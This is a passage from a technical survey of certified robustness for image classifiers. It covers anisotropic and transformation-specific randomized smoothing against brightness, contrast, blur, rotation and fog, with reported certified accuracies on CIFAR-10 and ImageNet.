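For a CIFAR-10 network trained with Gaussian augmentation, the average proxy radius was 0.72 with fixed, even noise, 1.12 with even noise tuned to each image, and 1.77 with ANCER. On ImageNet, the averages were 1.10, 1.23 and 1.98. These averages use the best noise level at each radius, so they aren't comparable with the ACRs for a single σ. The largest ball inside the ellipsoid also grew to an average radius of 1.45 on CIFAR-10 and 1.81 on ImageNet.

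Neither the certified radius nor the proxy radius would be a good measure of protection against brightening. The certified radius is the radius of the largest ball inside the ellipsoid, which depends on the shortest axis. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022) points out that extra noise in other dimensions therefore leaves it unchanged. Making one of 3,072 axes eight times as long raises the proxy radius by only 0.07%. A useful report on low-frequency protection would give the allowance σ(k)·R for each frequency.

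Choosing the noise separately for each image also weakens the guarantee. The theorem compares the votes for x and x + δ under the same noise, but a classifier in use receives x + δ and would choose its noise based on that image. Eiras and colleagues handle this by storing the regions they have certified, checking new images against them, and abstaining where two regions overlap. Hong and colleagues argue that their image-specific noise is sound because it depends only on the clean image and stays fixed for every perturbed version. This is mathematically correct, but a deployed classifier doesn't have the clean image. Their other two methods avoid the problem by using one noise pattern for all images.

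*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* also keeps the noise fixed as the image changes. Its noise follows the directions in which the 500 most similar training images vary. Photographs differ from one another mostly at low frequencies, so the resulting ellipsoids are probably longest in low-frequency directions. In the smile-detection test on ordinary face images, the method certified the correct label for 92% of images at a noise scale of 0.5, versus 45% for ordinary smoothing.

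Those percentages overstate the difference. The two methods use very different amounts of noise at the same scale, and the percentages count certificates of any size. The ellipsoid also has no width outside its 500 or fewer directions, so it doesn't cover even faint pixel noise.

*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) keeps the noise even, but estimates how quickly the vote changes around the image as well as the vote itself. From these it calculates a radius for changes within a chosen subspace, which could be the low frequencies. That radius is larger if low-frequency changes have little effect on the vote, so the gain may be small for the smoothed classifiers of Sun and colleagues, which were weakest at those frequencies.

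### Why many directions are expensive

Brightening was easy to certify because it needed strong noise in only one direction. The cloud in a foggy picture could have almost any smooth shape, so certifying it would need strong noise in all the low-frequency directions. A 32 × 32 colour image has 147 coefficients within four cycles of zero frequency, 49 in each colour channel. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 in each coefficient has a total energy of 588, compared with about 96 in the same band for a typical photograph with a standard deviation of 0.25 per pixel. The noise would hide the coarse shapes that a smoothed classifier mainly relies on, and certifying a cloud of norm 5.54 would still require the winning class to get 99.72% of the vote.

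Lost contrast is harder still, because it weakens every grating in the picture together. Suppose the noise is as strong as the photograph at every frequency, which would already make most pictures very hard to recognise. Reducing the contrast by a fraction q changes each of the 3,072 coefficients by roughly q times the noise's standard deviation, so the certificate requires

q · √3072 < R

For R = 2.77, this allows a contrast reduction of 5%. Ordinary pixel noise with the same total energy also allows 5%, so matching the noise to the photograph's spectrum does not help.

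But reducing an image's contrast also moves it in a single direction, towards its mean, although that direction differs for each image. Adding noise along that direction randomly changes the contrast, and a classifier can be smoothed directly over these changes.

### Randomising brightness and contrast

Transformation-specific smoothing replaces pixel noise with random settings of a specific transformation, such as blur or a change in brightness or contrast. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) classifies many copies of the image, each transformed with a random setting, and takes a majority vote over the labels. The certificate then covers a range of settings instead of a distance between images.

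The simplest case is brightness. If the random shifts have standard deviation τ, the label is safe for every shift b with

|b| < τ · Φ⁻¹(pA)

With τ = 0.4, the level used for ImageNet, certifying a shift of 0.4 requires the top class to win only 84% of the vote. On a 32 × 32 colour image, this τ is like noise with a standard deviation of 22 along the constant direction and none in any other direction. The ellipsoid can be this long because it has shrunk to a line.

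Contrast takes more work because it interacts with brightness. Li and colleagues write the two together as eᵏ·(x + b), so a change of contrast also rescales the brightness shift. If the random values of k and b have standard deviations σ and τ, the certificate covers every pair for which

√( (k/σ)² + (b·eᵏ/τ)² ) < ½ · ( Φ⁻¹(pA′) − Φ⁻¹(pB′) )

Here pA′ and pB′ are the two vote shares after a correction for the rescaling. This correction can make certification much harder. With σ = τ = 0.4, certifying a reduction to 60% of the original contrast requires a vote share of about 99.4%, even with no change in brightness.

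The table gives certified accuracies for 500 test images, in per cent, and the accuracy of an undefended network under the strongest attack that Li and colleagues tried.

| Transformation | CIFAR-10, certified | CIFAR-10, undefended | ImageNet, certified | ImageNet, undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±0.4 | 87.0 | 42.6 | 70.0 | 18.4 |
| Brightness ±0.4 and contrast ±40% | 82.4 | 9.6 | 61.4 | 0.0 |
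| Gaussian blur | 63.6 | 3.4 | 51.6 | 8.2 |
| Blur, sideways shift, brightness and contrast | 58.2 | 5.6 | 32.8 | 4.0 |
| Rotation ±30° | 63.6 | 21.4 | 30.4 | 37.0 |
| Rotation ±30° and brightness ±0.2 | 61.4 | 9.0 | 26.8 | 21.2 |

Protecting against brightness changes lowers clean accuracy only slightly. On clean ImageNet images, the classifier smoothed at τ = 0.4 is 72.2% accurate, compared with 74.4% for the undefended network. Protecting against rotation lowers clean accuracy much more, to 46.2%.

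The contrast result covers part of the benchmark's contrast corruption. Fading an image towards its mean is the same as scaling down its pixel values and then brightening it, although the match is exact only if the three colour channels have the same mean. The certified ranges allow both operations, down to 60% of the original contrast. Only the mildest contrast level in CIFAR-10-C falls within this range, and no level in ImageNet-C does.

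Blur weakens high frequencies. The CIFAR-10 certificate covers blur radii of up to four pixels, and a four-pixel blur reduces a wave of four cycles per image to less than 1% of its strength. For nearly two thirds of the images, the label therefore provably stays the same when almost all detail finer than that is removed.

### Combining transformations

Applying two combinations of brightness, contrast, blur and sideways shift in a row is the same as applying one combination with different settings, so Li and colleagues could derive an explicit condition for all four together. The certified ranges are much smaller, though. On CIFAR-10, the four-way certificate allows a blur radius of one pixel, a shift of five pixels, and changes of 10% in brightness and contrast.

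Rotations don't combine in this way. Rotating an image requires interpolating between pixels, so two rotations of 15° give a slightly different picture from one of 30°. Li and colleagues instead rotate the image to many closely spaced angles and certify an ordinary ℓ2 ball around each result. They also calculate the largest distance between the image at any angle and the nearest sample. If that distance is smaller than every ball's radius, the balls cover the whole range of rotations. Certification with this framework took up to about 200 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 200 to 2,000 seconds on ImageNet.

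Each percentage in the table is for a classifier trained and smoothed for that transformation. A certificate for brightness does not cover rotation, and the two certificates cannot be combined afterwards. Protection against both, or against small pixel changes as well, has to be designed in from the start. When Li and colleagues combined rotation and brightness with an ℓ2 change of up to 0.05, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 61.4% to 55.2%.

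Later work extends certification to more transformations. *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (2021) covers gamma correction, which raises every brightness value to a power and so changes the mid-tones most. *GSmooth* (2022) targets more complex transformations, on the grounds that earlier methods could handle only mathematically convenient ones.

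### Fog has too many settings

The method used for rotation could in principle certify a simple kind of fog. In the benchmark, adding more of one fixed fog pattern moves the image along a straight line. If the thickest fog changes a CIFAR-10 image by a norm of 10, certified balls of radius 0.25 around about 20 foggy images, spaced 0.5 apart, would cover that line. The classifier would have to label each of those images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.25.

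This would certify the image against one cloud. If the cloud's shape had ten independent settings, each needing 20 steps, the same method would need about ten trillion pictures. Real fog is even more complicated because it thickens with distance and depends on the light. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020), which generates fog to mislead systems that predict steering angles, argues that handcrafted models of fog can't capture the variation between scenes. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) makes a similar criticism of handcrafted training corruptions and favours generative models that learn from real corrupted images.

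A learned model can also define the set of changes that a certificate covers. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, trained a generator on pairs of clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The generator produces a corrupted image from a clean one and a vector z. The permitted corruptions are all the images it can produce with ‖z‖ below some limit, and smoothing adds noise to z instead of to the pixels.

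The certificates covered the easier corruptions. With the strongest noise, 39.4% of images had a correct label and a certified radius of 3.9, which is enough to include half of the corrupted test images. No images met both conditions at a radius of 10.2, which includes three quarters of the corrupted images. With 10,000 copies, 10.2 was the largest radius possible at that noise level, so a certificate there needed a unanimous vote. Defocus blur and JPEG compression lie mostly within 3.9, while fog, frost and snow lie beyond 5.

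Even a much larger radius would certify only the generator's version of fog, which differs slightly from the benchmark's. The generator's closest match to a corrupted picture had an average error of 0.005. If this is a mean squared error per pixel value, the ℓ2 distance between the match and the real corrupted picture is nearly 4, much more than an ordinary certificate at σ = 0.25 can cover.

Wong and Kolter had some success with real changes in lighting, which are mostly low-frequency. They used photographs of rooms under 25 different lights to certify a network that labels the material at each pixel. At a radius that includes half of the lighting changes, certified accuracy was 12.4%, while accuracy under changed lighting without a certificate was 30.7%.

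*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses text prompts to define variations in colour, style, texture or background, and certifies how far each can go before the label changes. This could make fog easy to specify, but someone would still have to show that real foggy photographs follow the direction the prompt defines. The paper notes that such variations have no standard quantitative ground truth, and it relies partly on inspecting examples.

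### Certificates compared with augmentation

Augmentation doesn't need an exact description of the corruption. FourierMix, for example, improved certified radii on corruptions not used in training. But those certificates don't prove that a scene gets the same label in clear weather and in fog, which a transformation certificate could prove.

Li and colleagues tested how well a transformation-specific classifier copes with corruptions outside its certificate. They used the version smoothed over blur, sideways shifts, brightness and contrast, and measured ordinary accuracy at the harshest severity. The results, in per cent, were:

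| Test | Undefended | AugMix | TSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C accuracy | 53.9 | 65.6 | 67.4 |
| ImageNet-C accuracy | 18.3 | 25.7 | 21.9 |
| Certified against the four transformations, CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 58.2 |
| Certified against the four transformations, ImageNet | 0.0 | 0.0 | 32.8 |

The paper describes the corruptions as unforeseen, but CIFAR-10-C includes brightness, contrast and several kinds of blur, all close to what the classifier was trained on. This overlap could easily explain the classifier's 1.8-point lead on the benchmark. The averages also don't show how it did on images with fog.

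Nobody appears to have combined the two approaches, but they could work together because the ellipsoid theorem holds for any base classifier. FourierMix trains a network on changes with roughly the spectrum of a photograph, so that network might tolerate stronger smoothing noise at a few of the lowest frequencies.
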